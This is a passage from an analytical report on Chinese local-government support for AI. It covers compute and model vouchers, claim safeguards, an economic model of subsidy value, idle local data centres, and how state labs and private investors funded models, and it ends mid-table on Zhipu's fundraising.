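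The company must operate in the zone and use the chips to train or run models. It may claim only for the chips, not for storage, networking or security. To claim for January to June 2026, it applies online between 31 August and 20 September and submits the contract, tax invoices, proof of payment, audited accounts and a statement of the compute it used.

One office checks that the file is complete and another examines the claim. A panel of experts reviews it, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. The zone then publishes the names of the successful companies and, if nobody objects, pays them.

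The refund covers up to 30% of the bill, to a limit of 20 million yuan per company each year. At the 30% rate, a company reaches the limit with a bill of about 67 million yuan. The zone's annual budget is 100 million yuan, so five companies at the limit would use it up.

A refund of this kind does little for a start-up that has run out of cash. A company that paid for chips in January 2026 could not apply until the end of August. Shanghai has tried to remove the delay. In March 2026 it advertised vouchers that let companies use compute before paying and receive some support without applying, according to Huanqiu's *上海宣布建立国内最大算力调度平台* (2026).

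Rules on suppliers vary. Under Shanghai's October 2023 policy, a developer could claim only for compute that the city's scheduling platform managed. Jiangxi province settles claims through a provincial platform under its rules for compute and data vouchers (*江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*). The Beijing zone requires the company to be local, but its guide doesn't require the chips to be.

Most schemes exclude suppliers with ties to the applicant. Under Beijing's city-level rules, *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), the supplier and applicant may not own any part of each other, even indirectly, share directors or senior managers, or split revenue. This prevents a group from billing itself and claiming a refund. It also excludes companies that train on their own chips, because they have no rent to claim. Read literally, the rule would stop a start-up from claiming for chips rented from an investor. That could matter a great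 deal, because Alibaba, a leading seller of cloud computing, had invested in Zhipu, Baichuan, 01.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax by March 2024, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The company pays most of the cost, and local treasuries share the rest. In Quanzhou, a manufacturing city in Fujian province, the city and the county each pay half of the subsidy under *泉州市支持人工智能产业发展若干措施* (2025). The subsidy refunds 30% of the cost, up to 300,000 yuan a year, so the city pays at most 150,000 yuan a year per company.

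### The spread from compute to model use and data

Chengdu, in south-western China, piloted compute vouchers in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* reports that in December of that year the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, recommended vouchers in its guidance for a national network of data centres. Cities that adopted vouchers later may have been following the central government rather than copying Chengdu.

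By March 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, which drew on the Financial Times. A typical voucher was worth $140,000 to $280,000 (roughly 1 million to 2 million yuan). MERICS gives a wider range of 1 million to 10 million yuan a year for each organisation, with refunds averaging 10% to 30% of a purchase. Some schemes were also open to users outside AI.

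In 2024, local governments began to subsidise the use of models. A model voucher (模型券) refunds part of what a company pays to use someone else's model, whether over the internet or on its own computers. A data voucher does the same for training data, usually text. Model vouchers bring customers to existing developers, so they increase the number of models less directly than training subsidies do. They also make filing more valuable. Shenzhen's industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局) lets companies claim only for models filed with the national internet regulator.

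Shanghai announced the largest set of vouchers in July 2025, a total of 1 billion yuan for compute, models and data. *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025) set the basic refund on compute at up to 30%, but allowed the city and its districts to jointly pay all of a young, small company's rent for up to a year. Tom's Hardware gives a maximum of 80%, but that rate does not appear in the official text.

Shenzhen set aside 500 million yuan a year to reduce the cost of developing and training models, according to Yicai Global's *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector*. The subsidy covers up to half the cost of compute, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026). In February 2025, Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, released a draft policy for consultation that proposed compute subsidies, including refunds of up to half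 the bill for Chinese-made compute.

| Place and voucher | Budget | Highest refund | Limit per company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, compute | 600 million yuan | 30%, or 100% for some young companies | None given for the basic refund | Shanghai's 2025 measures |
| Shanghai, model use | 300 million yuan | 50% | 5 million yuan | Shanghai's 2025 measures |
| Shanghai, data | 100 million yuan | 30% | 5 million yuan | Shanghai's 2025 measures |
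| Shenzhen, training | 500 million yuan a year | 50% | None given | Yicai Global; Qian and colleagues |
| Shenzhen, model use | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | Normally 1 million yuan a year, at most 2 million | Yicai Global; Shenzhen's industry bureau |
| Beijing development area, compute | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | Development area guide |
| Zhongguancun Science City, compute (draft) | Up to 300 million yuan a year | 50% for Chinese-made compute | 20 million yuan a year, more for major projects | Draft policy |

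The amounts have continued to rise. Huanqiu reported in March 2026 that Shanghai was offering 1 billion yuan of compute vouchers a year, though this may be the combined total for the three kinds. Yicai Global (2026) reported that in July 2026 the city offered up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent compute for industrial models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). That is eight times the maximum newspapers reported for Shanghai in 2023.

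### What the money could buy

In July 2023, Cheng reported that Shanghai would refund up to 30% of a company's spending on compute, capped at 5 million yuan. The city's October policy offers up to 10%, with no stated maximum. The two may be different schemes, or the city may have become less generous. The table shows the most a company could receive under each.

| Company's compute bill | Refund under the July terms | Share of the bill | Refund under the October terms |
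|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan | 30% | 0.5 million yuan |
| 16.7 million yuan | 5 million yuan | 30% | 1.7 million yuan |
| 40 million yuan | 5 million yuan | 12.5% | 4 million yuan |
| 100 million yuan | 5 million yuan | 5% | 10 million yuan |

Under the July terms, each extra yuan of compute cost a company 0.70 yuan until its bill reached 16.7 million yuan. After that it paid the full price for any further compute, so the subsidy gave it no reason to train a larger model. Six companies with bills of 16.7 million yuan would together receive 30 million yuan, while one company that spent the same total would receive 5 million. A cap like this spreads public money over many small projects. The October terms favour a large developer once its bill passes 50 million yuan.

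DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, put the compute cost of training at $5.576 million, or about 40 million yuan. That is almost exactly the size of Beijing's whole first batch of subsidies in 2023, which the city meant for several companies.

Even that comparison overstates how much of a model's cost the subsidy could cover. DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training of V3 and, according to DeepSeek's report, excludes earlier research and experiments. Staff pay and the cost of running the model for users are extra. DeepSeek also trained V3 unusually cheaply. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for a model on the scale of GPT-4, about 18 times Beijing's first batch.

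At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, a typical voucher of $140,000 to $280,000 would buy 70,000 to 140,000 chip-hours, or 2.5% to 5% of what was needed to train V3. It could not have paid for the final training of a model that competed with the leaders in 2024.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly judges vouchers sufficient for smaller, specialised models or for some of a start-up's running costs, but not for large general-purpose models. A research institute under China's industry ministry says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that a foundation model needs a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips. That overstates the minimum, since DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3. But the institute also says that small and medium-sized data centres are sufficient for adapting models, running them, or training ones with up to roughly 10 billion parameters.

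Vouchers therefore cannot explain why the leading developers entered the field, and MERICS notes that most Chinese developers rely mainly on private funding. Vouchers may account for some of the small and adapted models in the official counts, for which a refund of a million yuan covered a substantial part of the cost.

City-level support in Beijing has been more useful to large developers. *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025) required companies claiming for training a large model to have a compute bill of at least 80 million yuan, which ruled out most start-ups. A platform that sold access to models had to meet the same minimum, handle a trillion tokens a day and pass the subsidy on to more than 500 companies. In 2026 the city dropped this minimum and added a category for models that completed their filing after 1 January that year. The new category rewards a company for releasing another model, making it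 one of the clearest incentives for duplication in any of the schemes.

### Claims and safeguards

The announced budgets are ceilings, so a city can advertise 600 million yuan of vouchers without spending it. Neither Shanghai's 2025 measures nor its spring 2026 call for applications includes the amount companies had claimed. Without such figures, nobody can work out from the budgets how many models the vouchers helped to produce.

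The rule changes have more than one possible explanation. Beijing may have lowered its minimum bill because too few companies qualified, or because officials had decided to support different projects. Shanghai's call for applications, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), provides for four rounds of claims that year and allows compute suppliers to apply on behalf of their customers. The city may have made both changes because small companies had found the process difficult, or because there was more demand than it could handle in one round.

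Shanghai's safeguards are meant to prevent abuses such as two companies agreeing a false price for chips that nobody switches on. An applicant must list each training task, with the type and number of chips and the start and finish times to the second. It must also bring the original computer logs to the review so that inspectors can check any entry. The form compares the chip-days a company rented with the chip-days it used, which would reveal idle chips. An auditor checks the claim against contracts and bank records, and a company that breaks the rules must return the money.

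These checks can catch false bills more easily than redundant models, because a company that trained a near-copy of an existing model would still have genuine logs and invoices. Applicants also have to describe what they achieved, so whether a redundant model is subsidized depends largely on how demanding the reviewers are.

### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian and colleagues ask when such subsidies are worth their cost to consumers. In their economic model, one company owns a foundation model, and two others pay to adapt it and then compete for customers. Each of the two chooses an amount V of specialised training data, and the quality of its product is α + V, where α is the quality of the foundation model.

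Preparing an amount of data V costs the adapting company kV², and the computing to train on it costs the model's owner cV², so doubling the data quadruples both costs. The owner first sets its prices for training and for use. The other two companies then choose how much data to use and what to charge. Consumers buy more from a company whose product is cheaper or better.

The government pays a share of the owner's computing cost. The owner then charges less for training, so the other companies train on more data and their products improve. In the model, consumers always gain. Qian and colleagues measure that gain as the rise in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. They count a subsidy as cost-effective only if the gain exceeds the public money spent.

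A subsidy can pass this test only if c + 2k is below a threshold, which means computing and data preparation must both be fairly cheap. Otherwise, improving the product remains expensive even with the subsidy, and the government spends more than consumers gain. In the simplest case, where α is zero and the two companies sell in separate markets, the threshold is 1. The table applies the model's equations to that case, with k at 0.3 and amounts in arbitrary units.

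| Computing cost, c | Share the government pays | Consumers' gain | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.862 | 1.020 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.042 | 0.069 |

When computing is cheap, the 30% subsidy is worth its cost but the 80% subsidy is not. At the higher rate, the owner cuts its training price so far that the other companies train on more data than the improvement is worth, and the government pays for most of the extra computing. When computing is expensive, even the 30% subsidy is not worth its cost.

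If the model is right, vouchers were probably worse value in 2023, when advanced chips were scarce in China, than they would be once computing became cheaper. The model also casts doubt on Shanghai's offer to pay all of some companies' rent, although the offer's one-year limit keeps the cost down. Most Chinese schemes have caps, which protect the budget but remove the incentive for any company that has reached them. Qian and colleagues do not model such caps.

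The economic model only partly fits the hundred model war. It covers the adaptation of a single foundation model with one owner and no rivals, so it cannot show whether a city should help pay for another. It also assumes that the government subsidises the foundation model's owner, while Chinese cities mostly refund the company that rents the chips. The calculation leaves out company profits, local taxes and national security, any of which could matter more to a city or the central government than the gain to consumers.

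A shortage of chips can also weaken the subsidy. Silicon UK reported that in early 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their advanced Nvidia chips for themselves and their important customers, and one founder complained that cloud companies had cancelled contracts. Refunds don't increase the supply of chips, so when supply is fixed, companies with vouchers can bid up the rent, and part of the subsidy goes to whoever owns the data centre. That owner may be the city itself if the voucher is valid only for local compute.

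## The AI data centres that local governments built

Local governments had paid for some of the data centres where companies used compute vouchers to rent chips. In Chinese policy, a data centre built around AI chips is called an intelligent computing centre (智算中心). Local governments, state-owned companies and private investors announced more than 500 such projects in 2023 and 2024, and many of the finished centres had few customers. By mid-2026 demand had recovered, and even small towns were planning new centres.

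### Why a local government would build one

A city can announce a data centre and count its construction towards economic growth long before anyone knows whether customers will come. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, describes officials in poorer western regions who hoped data centres would attract investment and improve their political standing. According to Che's *Tech war*, an October 2024 news report, an employee of a Chinese chip start-up complained that provincial governments gave little thought to how the finished centres would operate. City leaders seldom stay long in one post, so the leader who opens a centre may have left by the time it turns out to have no customers.

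Cheap electricity was another reason. Solar power in the west can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist. Western wind and solar farms often produce more than the grid can take, and data centres use power day and night. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the central government now wants data centres to absorb this surplus.

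Data centres also gave local governments something to build after the property slump. A March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review linked the boom to officials' search for a new source of growth. A data centre needs land, loans and building contractors, as a housing estate does, but it brings in less public income because cities often attract operators with low rent and tax breaks.

Zhangjiakou, a former coal and steel city north-west of Beijing, had 48 data centres by 2025 and a new AI centre costing 20 billion yuan. The city government's debt rose from 87.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 154.7 billion in 2024, while its new industries brought in little tax, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Industrial Hub Stakes Future on Green High Tech* (2025). Zhangjiakou was also investing heavily in wind and solar power, so data centres account for only part of that debt.

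### Who paid and who ran the centres

A city-owned company often leads the project, puts in some of the money and borrows the rest from banks. The local government can also issue special bonds, which are meant for projects that will earn enough to repay the debt. That rule gives a project's sponsors an incentive to make optimistic forecasts of demand.

Government guidance funds are another source of funding. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, set up a fund of 2 billion yuan and had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing facilities, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has a fund of 3 billion yuan for computing, AI and data (廉, 2026). The city also sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers, which help the centres find customers.

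The operator may be a city company, a state-owned telecoms company or a private firm. Wenzhou's municipal data company opened the city's centre, and China Mobile built one in Harbin with 18,000 Chinese-made chips. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the same province as Harbin, signed a 14-billion-yuan deal with a construction company from Hainan, at the other end of the country.

In April 2026 Jinko Power, a solar developer that had never invested in computing, agreed in principle with the north-western city of Zhongwei to build a computing centre with about 50,000 server cabinets. The project would cost about 24.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). Jinko Power would lease out the cabinets, and its tenants would presumably bring their own chips and bear the loss if those chips stood idle.

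An owner that buys the chips itself takes a much bigger risk. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites an estimate that a centre with 1,250 servers could cost up to 1 billion yuan a year to run, mostly for electricity and depreciation. If each server holds eight chips, a common design, that comes to about 11 yuan per chip per hour. At the rate DeepSeek assumed for its chips, $2 (about 14 yuan) an hour, the centre would have to rent out roughly four-fifths of its chip-hours to cover its costs. The true threshold is somewhat lower because idle chips use less electricity, though they still lose value.

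### From boom to glut

The boom began in spring 2023, when companies raced to stockpile AI chips, and peaked between late 2023 and early 2024, according to *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a commentary in the Shanghai magazine Sixth Tone. The central government encouraged the boom. In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)'s *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* called for more AI compute and set yearly targets to 2025. Developers had completed at least 150 of the 500 or more announced projects by the end of 2024.

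Complaints began almost as soon as the centres appeared. In late 2023 the Chinese outlet AI Technology Review reported idle servers and even some closures. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, warned that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans while demand was still limited. By January 2025 some owners had chips they had never unboxed, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025).

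According to the best-known measure of the glut, up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused in early 2025. English-language reports took the figure from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which attributes it to two Chinese technology publications, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. AIwire's summary of the investigation, *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), attributes it more generally to Chinese news outlets.

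The figure of up to 80% unused is a press estimate, which MIT Technology Review repeats without listing the centres or defining "unused". "Up to" makes it an upper limit, so the average could have been much lower. The exact percentage is not well supported, but the glut is. Contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company all described centres that were struggling to survive.

### Why the chips stood idle

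Many centres were far from their customers. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Che that the idle ones tended to be outside the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. The Strategist reports that remote regions lacked fast fibre-optic lines and skilled staff, and that some centres in western China used as little as 20% to 30% of their capacity.

Distance alone does not necessarily rule out a site. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry institute, puts the acceptable delay for a chatbot at around 50 milliseconds and reports that data can travel between the country's main computing hubs in about 20 milliseconds. A well-connected western hub can therefore serve chatbot users in Shanghai, but a county without such connections may not be able to.

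Small centres could not attract developers who wanted to train large models. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so a developer can't easily replace one large cluster with ten small ones in different cities. Developers could still use small centres to adapt or run models, but the new centres planned mainly to rent out chips for training.

The choice of chips made matters worse. Che reports that officials tacitly ordered many government-backed projects to favour Chinese hardware, and that engineers found it hard to make different Chinese brands work together in large clusters. A former manager at SenseTime said Chinese chips could run only certain models, so companies that wanted to use foreign models needed Nvidia chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the American research group Epoch AI describes the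 software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Some operators also lacked the skills to run an AI data centre, reflecting a habit that CAICT calls "heavy on construction, light on operation". AIwire reports that many of the firms and investors involved knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. Inexperienced operators are less able to help customers move models onto unfamiliar chips or to keep training runs going when some chips fail.

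Finally, demand moved from training models to running them. After DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, more small companies gave up training their own models. Reports of idle servers from late 2023 show that the glut began over a year before R1, although Sixth Tone gives this shift in demand as the main cause. DeepSeek probably made the glut worse for large, remote training clusters. The shift could bring work to small centres near big cities, which had never been suitable for training large models.

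### How far use has recovered

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). An exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second. CAICT's figure for June 2025 was 788 exaflops, which is consistent with that growth rate. The ministry also put the utilisation rate of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%.

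The press estimate of 20% use and the ministry's rate of 71% about 18 months later are not directly comparable. The estimate was for new capacity only, while the ministry's rate covers "computing facilities", which probably include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. If three-quarters of the country's capacity were well established and 90% in use, and the rest were new and 20% in use, the national rate would be 72.5%. A rate like the ministry's could therefore coexist with a severe glut in new centres.

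The published account of the ministry's figure also does not define "utilisation". Suppose a centre owns 1,000 chips, rents out 800 of them, and has 600 running at a typical moment. Its utilisation is 80% if it counts rented chips and 60% if it counts running ones. Engineers also use a stricter measure, which is the calculations that the running chips perform for the model as a share of their theoretical maximum. CAICT considers 40% to 50% good on this measure. At 45%, the 600 running chips would do the work of 270 chips running at their theoretical maximum, so the same centre could report 27%.

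| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use, 2024 | Central processors in privately held servers, which are mostly not AI chips | Che |
| Up to 80% unused, early 2025 | Newly built computing capacity | AIwire |
| 20% to 30% in use | The emptiest western data centres | The Strategist |
| Over 80% in use since January 2023 | One AI supercomputing centre in Ningbo, on the east coast | CAICT |
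| 71.4% in use, mid-2026 | Computing facilities nationwide | Global Times |

The Ningbo centre was busy throughout the glut, so a city could fill an AI data centre even in the worst years. CAICT still reported in November 2025 that use varied widely and that the centres led by local governments and their companies had the most room to improve. The national average may hide the same differences today.

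Customers' purchases provide stronger evidence of recovery. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that AI agents have greatly increased the number of tokens models process. An agent may call a model dozens of times for a single task, rereading its earlier work each time, whereas a chatbot usually answers a question with one call. The claim comes from a study by the research firm IDC and Inspur, which sells servers and so benefits from such forecasts.

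Some newer projects, however, have long contracts with customers. In June 2026 a subsidiary of Guangdong-based Hec Tech signed a five-year deal worth 10 billion to 12 billion yuan to buy and run servers for a client, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026). It was Hec Tech's second big computing deal in a month. Many investors in 2023, by contrast, had bought their chips before looking for customers. Remote centres may also suit agents better than chatbots, since a few extra milliseconds matter little in a task that takes an hour.

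### The towns that joined in 2026

In July 2026 authorities in the southern city of Dongguan announced a plan to invest 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) in a computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town. They intend to finish the 9,000-acre park by 2030. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities are losing new projects to towns and counties, and reports that some experts expect overbuilding.

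Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre. That phase has a capacity of 15 exaflops, about 0.7% of the national total, and the second will double the centre's capacity. Local officials have said the centre will process data faster than traditional American supercomputers, but the comparison means little because capacity figures for AI centres are usually based on less precise calculations than those used to rank supercomputers.

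Jiashan avoids some of the mistakes of 2023 because it is close to Shanghai's companies and engineers. Shatian is riskier, since its centres will need customers and chips in 2030.

Lichuan, a city in the mountains of Hubei province, shows how a small place can make use of a data centre. It has few universities or technology companies, but it has a cool climate and cheap hydropower. Its AI centre offers about 150 petaflops, a hundredth of the capacity of Jiashan's first phase, and over 80% of that is in use, according to Global Times. A satellite company built a receiving station next door so it could process its data there.

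The centre also hosts models from iFlytek and DeepSeek. Local developers used its spare capacity to create a large model for tourism, which now powers guides for some of the 20 million people who visit the area each year. At the precision CAICT uses for national totals, 150 petaflops is roughly equal to 150 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than a tenth of the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3, so the developers probably adapted an existing model.

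Lichuan's tourism model suggests another way local spending could have increased the number of models. A city with idle chips has already paid most of the cost of using them, so another model looks almost free. High utilisation therefore doesn't show that anyone would have paid full price for the work.

### Scattered chips and large training runs

From 2023 to early 2025, leading Chinese developers complained that they could not get enough advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in China could not rent out theirs. This was because developers mostly wanted large clusters of Nvidia chips, and many of the idle centres were small, remote or full of other brands of chip.

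Local governments may have held back China's largest models by spreading chips across too many places. The Nvidia chips that speculators left in their boxes were a clear loss, since American export controls made them hard to replace. The loss is less clear for Chinese-made chips, because local governments' orders may have given Chinese chipmakers the income to improve their products.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot, contains about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these match about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the data centre could supply to its computers, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which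 chips were inside.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. It had about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026. All 907,000 chips sold would together match about 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

By this calculation, the scattering of chips accounts for much of the gap between the largest single centres. But local governments did not buy all the chips outside Horinger, and many of those chips were doing other useful work. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so the site's limited size is not direct evidence of what local governments did.

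Concentrating chips in fewer data centres would not have given China more of them. On paper, the country's AI capacity in June 2026 was equal to about 2.2 million H100s, about twice that of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, and blame export controls for limiting its ability to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China could build some of the world's largest AI data centres. If so, the shortage of chips limited China more than local governments' choice of sites did.

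Telecoms companies have also found ways to train one model across several data centres. China Unicom linked centres 300 kilometres apart and kept over 95% of the performance of a single cluster, according to CAICT. China Mobile kept over 98% when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model across different centres. These trials used fast, specially built links, and a group of county data centres with different chips would probably do much worse.

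The leading developers needed such centres less. Alibaba has its own system that can expand to 100,000 chips, and Baidu has built a cluster of more than 10,000. Others rent compute abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

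## Who owned and paid for the models

Private companies built most of the best-known Chinese models of 2023 and paid for them mainly with private money. But state laboratories had done much of the earlier work, and in late 2024 city investment funds began buying large stakes in Zhipu, one of the leading start-ups. The claim that the state drove the surge is much more accurate for some of these developers than for others.

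### State laboratories

Before ChatGPT, state laboratories were central to Chinese model development. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab helped to develop at least 11 of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey, while companies working without universities or laboratories developed seven. State laboratories have no shareholders expecting a profit, although the officials who fund them can demand results.

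BAAI opened in November 2018. Its first large language model came seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In 2021 BAAI, Tsinghua University and Alibaba produced CogView, which generated images from text, as OpenAI's DALL-E did. BAAI was repeating American work at a time when few other Chinese developers were.

In mid-2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, and English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao consider it overhyped. The name covered a series of separate models, and no paper clearly described one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

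The following April, BAAI faced a plagiarism scandal over a 200-page survey it had published on the field, which contained more than ten copied sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had assigned the writing to students, giving them as little as a week per section. BAAI was under heavy pressure to compete with other top laboratories on publications, Ding and Xiao note, though this pressure did not come from shareholders.

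BAAI released its Aquila model in June 2023, when China already had dozens of other models. BAAI's earlier research probably contributed more to the surge than Aquila did. Tsinghua and BAAI developed the first GLM model with two other institutions in 2021, then worked with Zhipu on GLM-130B in 2022. Zhipu has built its business on the GLM series.

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Lab in 2018, and it has mostly contributed compute. It helped Huawei train PanGu-α, a model with about 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Huawei chips. Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, which took roughly a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3. The laboratory also helped Baidu train ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters.

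Peng Cheng Lab later built its own language model, PengCheng Mind. According to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, the model runs on MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to American AI software. PengCheng Mind did much the same job as other Chinese models, but it also gave China some protection against losing access to American software. The laboratory and Huawei are also linking computing centres into a network meant to supply compute as a power grid supplies electricity.

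In June 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime announced InternLM, a general language model with 104 billion parameters, and the laboratory has since released several new versions. In July 2023, the government put the laboratory in charge of a group working on national standards for large language models. According to MERICS, the other members were Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba. All of them were developing their own models, so the state was seeking common standards without requiring a common model.

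MERICS describes laboratories like Shanghai's as frontrunners in China, in contrast to the United States, where large technology companies lead. That description fits the years before ChatGPT better than 2023, when companies launched most of the prominent models.

Some people close to the state wanted it to take more control. Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of China's top political advisory body, complained that the hundred model war had scattered computing resources and delayed a national foundation model. He wanted the state to organise teams the way it once did to build nuclear weapons and satellites. His complaint suggests that the central government was not directing the surge.

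### State-owned enterprises

China's three state telecoms companies each built a family of general models. China Mobile has Jiutian, China Telecom has TeleChat and China Unicom has Yuanjing. The central government controls all three, so it was in effect paying for the same kind of product three times.

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises central state-owned enterprises, including the telecoms companies, on the government's behalf. In February 2024 it told these enterprises to make AI part of their overall planning. The telecoms companies had already begun work on models, so the instruction may have sped up that work but cannot have started it.

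The telecoms companies' models differed in some ways from private ones. In September 2024 China Telecom published a model with 115 billion parameters that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and China Mobile has trained a model across several data centres. These experiments could help other developers if American chips become harder to buy. As chatbots, however, the models offered little that customers could not get elsewhere.

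State telecoms companies also bought models from private developers. Telecoms customers provided 22 million yuan of Zhipu's revenue in 2023, about 17% of the total, according to the company's stock-market listing prospectus. In the first half of 2025, one of Zhipu's five largest customers was a telecoms operator's branch in Ningxia, a region in north-west China.

Other central state-owned enterprises mostly worked with experienced developers on models for their own industries. China National Petroleum Corporation, for example, developed its Kunlun model with China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. A model specialized in drilling and refining involves less duplication than another general chatbot.

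These enterprises face some pressure from outside shareholders. All three telecoms companies have shares listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and so does the oil company's main subsidiary, PetroChina. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the state, but they can lower the share price by selling if they dislike how a company spends its money. The laboratories have no outside shareholders.

### Private money in 2023

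The large technology companies paid for their models with money from existing businesses such as advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. According to TMTPost, Robin Li told Baidu staff in late 2022 that building a rival to ChatGPT would be hard but that the company had to do it. Within a few days in April 2023, Alibaba, SenseTime, Qihoo 360 and the games and internet company Kunlun Tech all presented models or opened them for testing. Beijing had already promised to support such models, but it did not announce its first subsidies until July.

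Some founders used their own money. Wang Xiaochuan said that he and his friends had put enough into Baichuan to get started, and that he did not want much pressure from investors so early. He still felt pressed for time, and began his open letter introducing the company by noting that it was the 131st day since ChatGPT's release.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a private developer without outside investors. Its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, already had money, engineers and about 10,000 AI chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in May 2023 that venture capitalists eventually need to sell their stakes, so they want to know when research will become a product. He planned to focus on models and put off designing applications.

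Most other start-ups needed investors. Zhipu raised 867 million yuan in the second half of 2023, more than the 529 million it spent on research that year. The largest investor was Meituan, a food-delivery company, which put in 300 million. The venture firm Capital Today put in 255 million, and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, put in 150 million.

About 2% of the 867 million came from the two funds that Zhipu's prospectus identifies as state-controlled. Both belonged to a venture firm that a Hunan provincial body ultimately controls. At least one other investor had raised some of its money from a local government, so the full public share was somewhat higher.

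In June 2023 Meituan also agreed to buy an entire start-up, Light Years Beyond, which had grown to about 70 people within months of its founding. Meituan said it wanted the company's technology and talent. It was therefore paying for two separate teams to develop general models that summer.

Alibaba backed five start-ups while developing its own model. Tencent, which also had its own model, put 200 million yuan into Zhipu in August 2024. Backing several rivals can protect an investor if most of them fail. An investor that puts 100 million yuan into each of five companies will still make money if four fail and the fifth returns more than 500 million.

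These investments produced high valuations. Liu's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers* reports that China had six model start-ups worth more than $1 billion each by the end of 2024. Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot were each worth over 20 billion yuan, while StepFun and 01.AI were worth less. In Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025), Wang Lixing, head of the investment bank China Renaissance, says that speculation about large models drove the early valuations.

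### How city funds bought into Zhipu

Public money later became much more important to Zhipu. The table breaks down its fundraising after ChatGPT's release by round, using figures from its prospectus. The last column covers funds that a local government controls or mostly financed.

| Round completed | Amount raised | Largest investor | Share from local-government funds |
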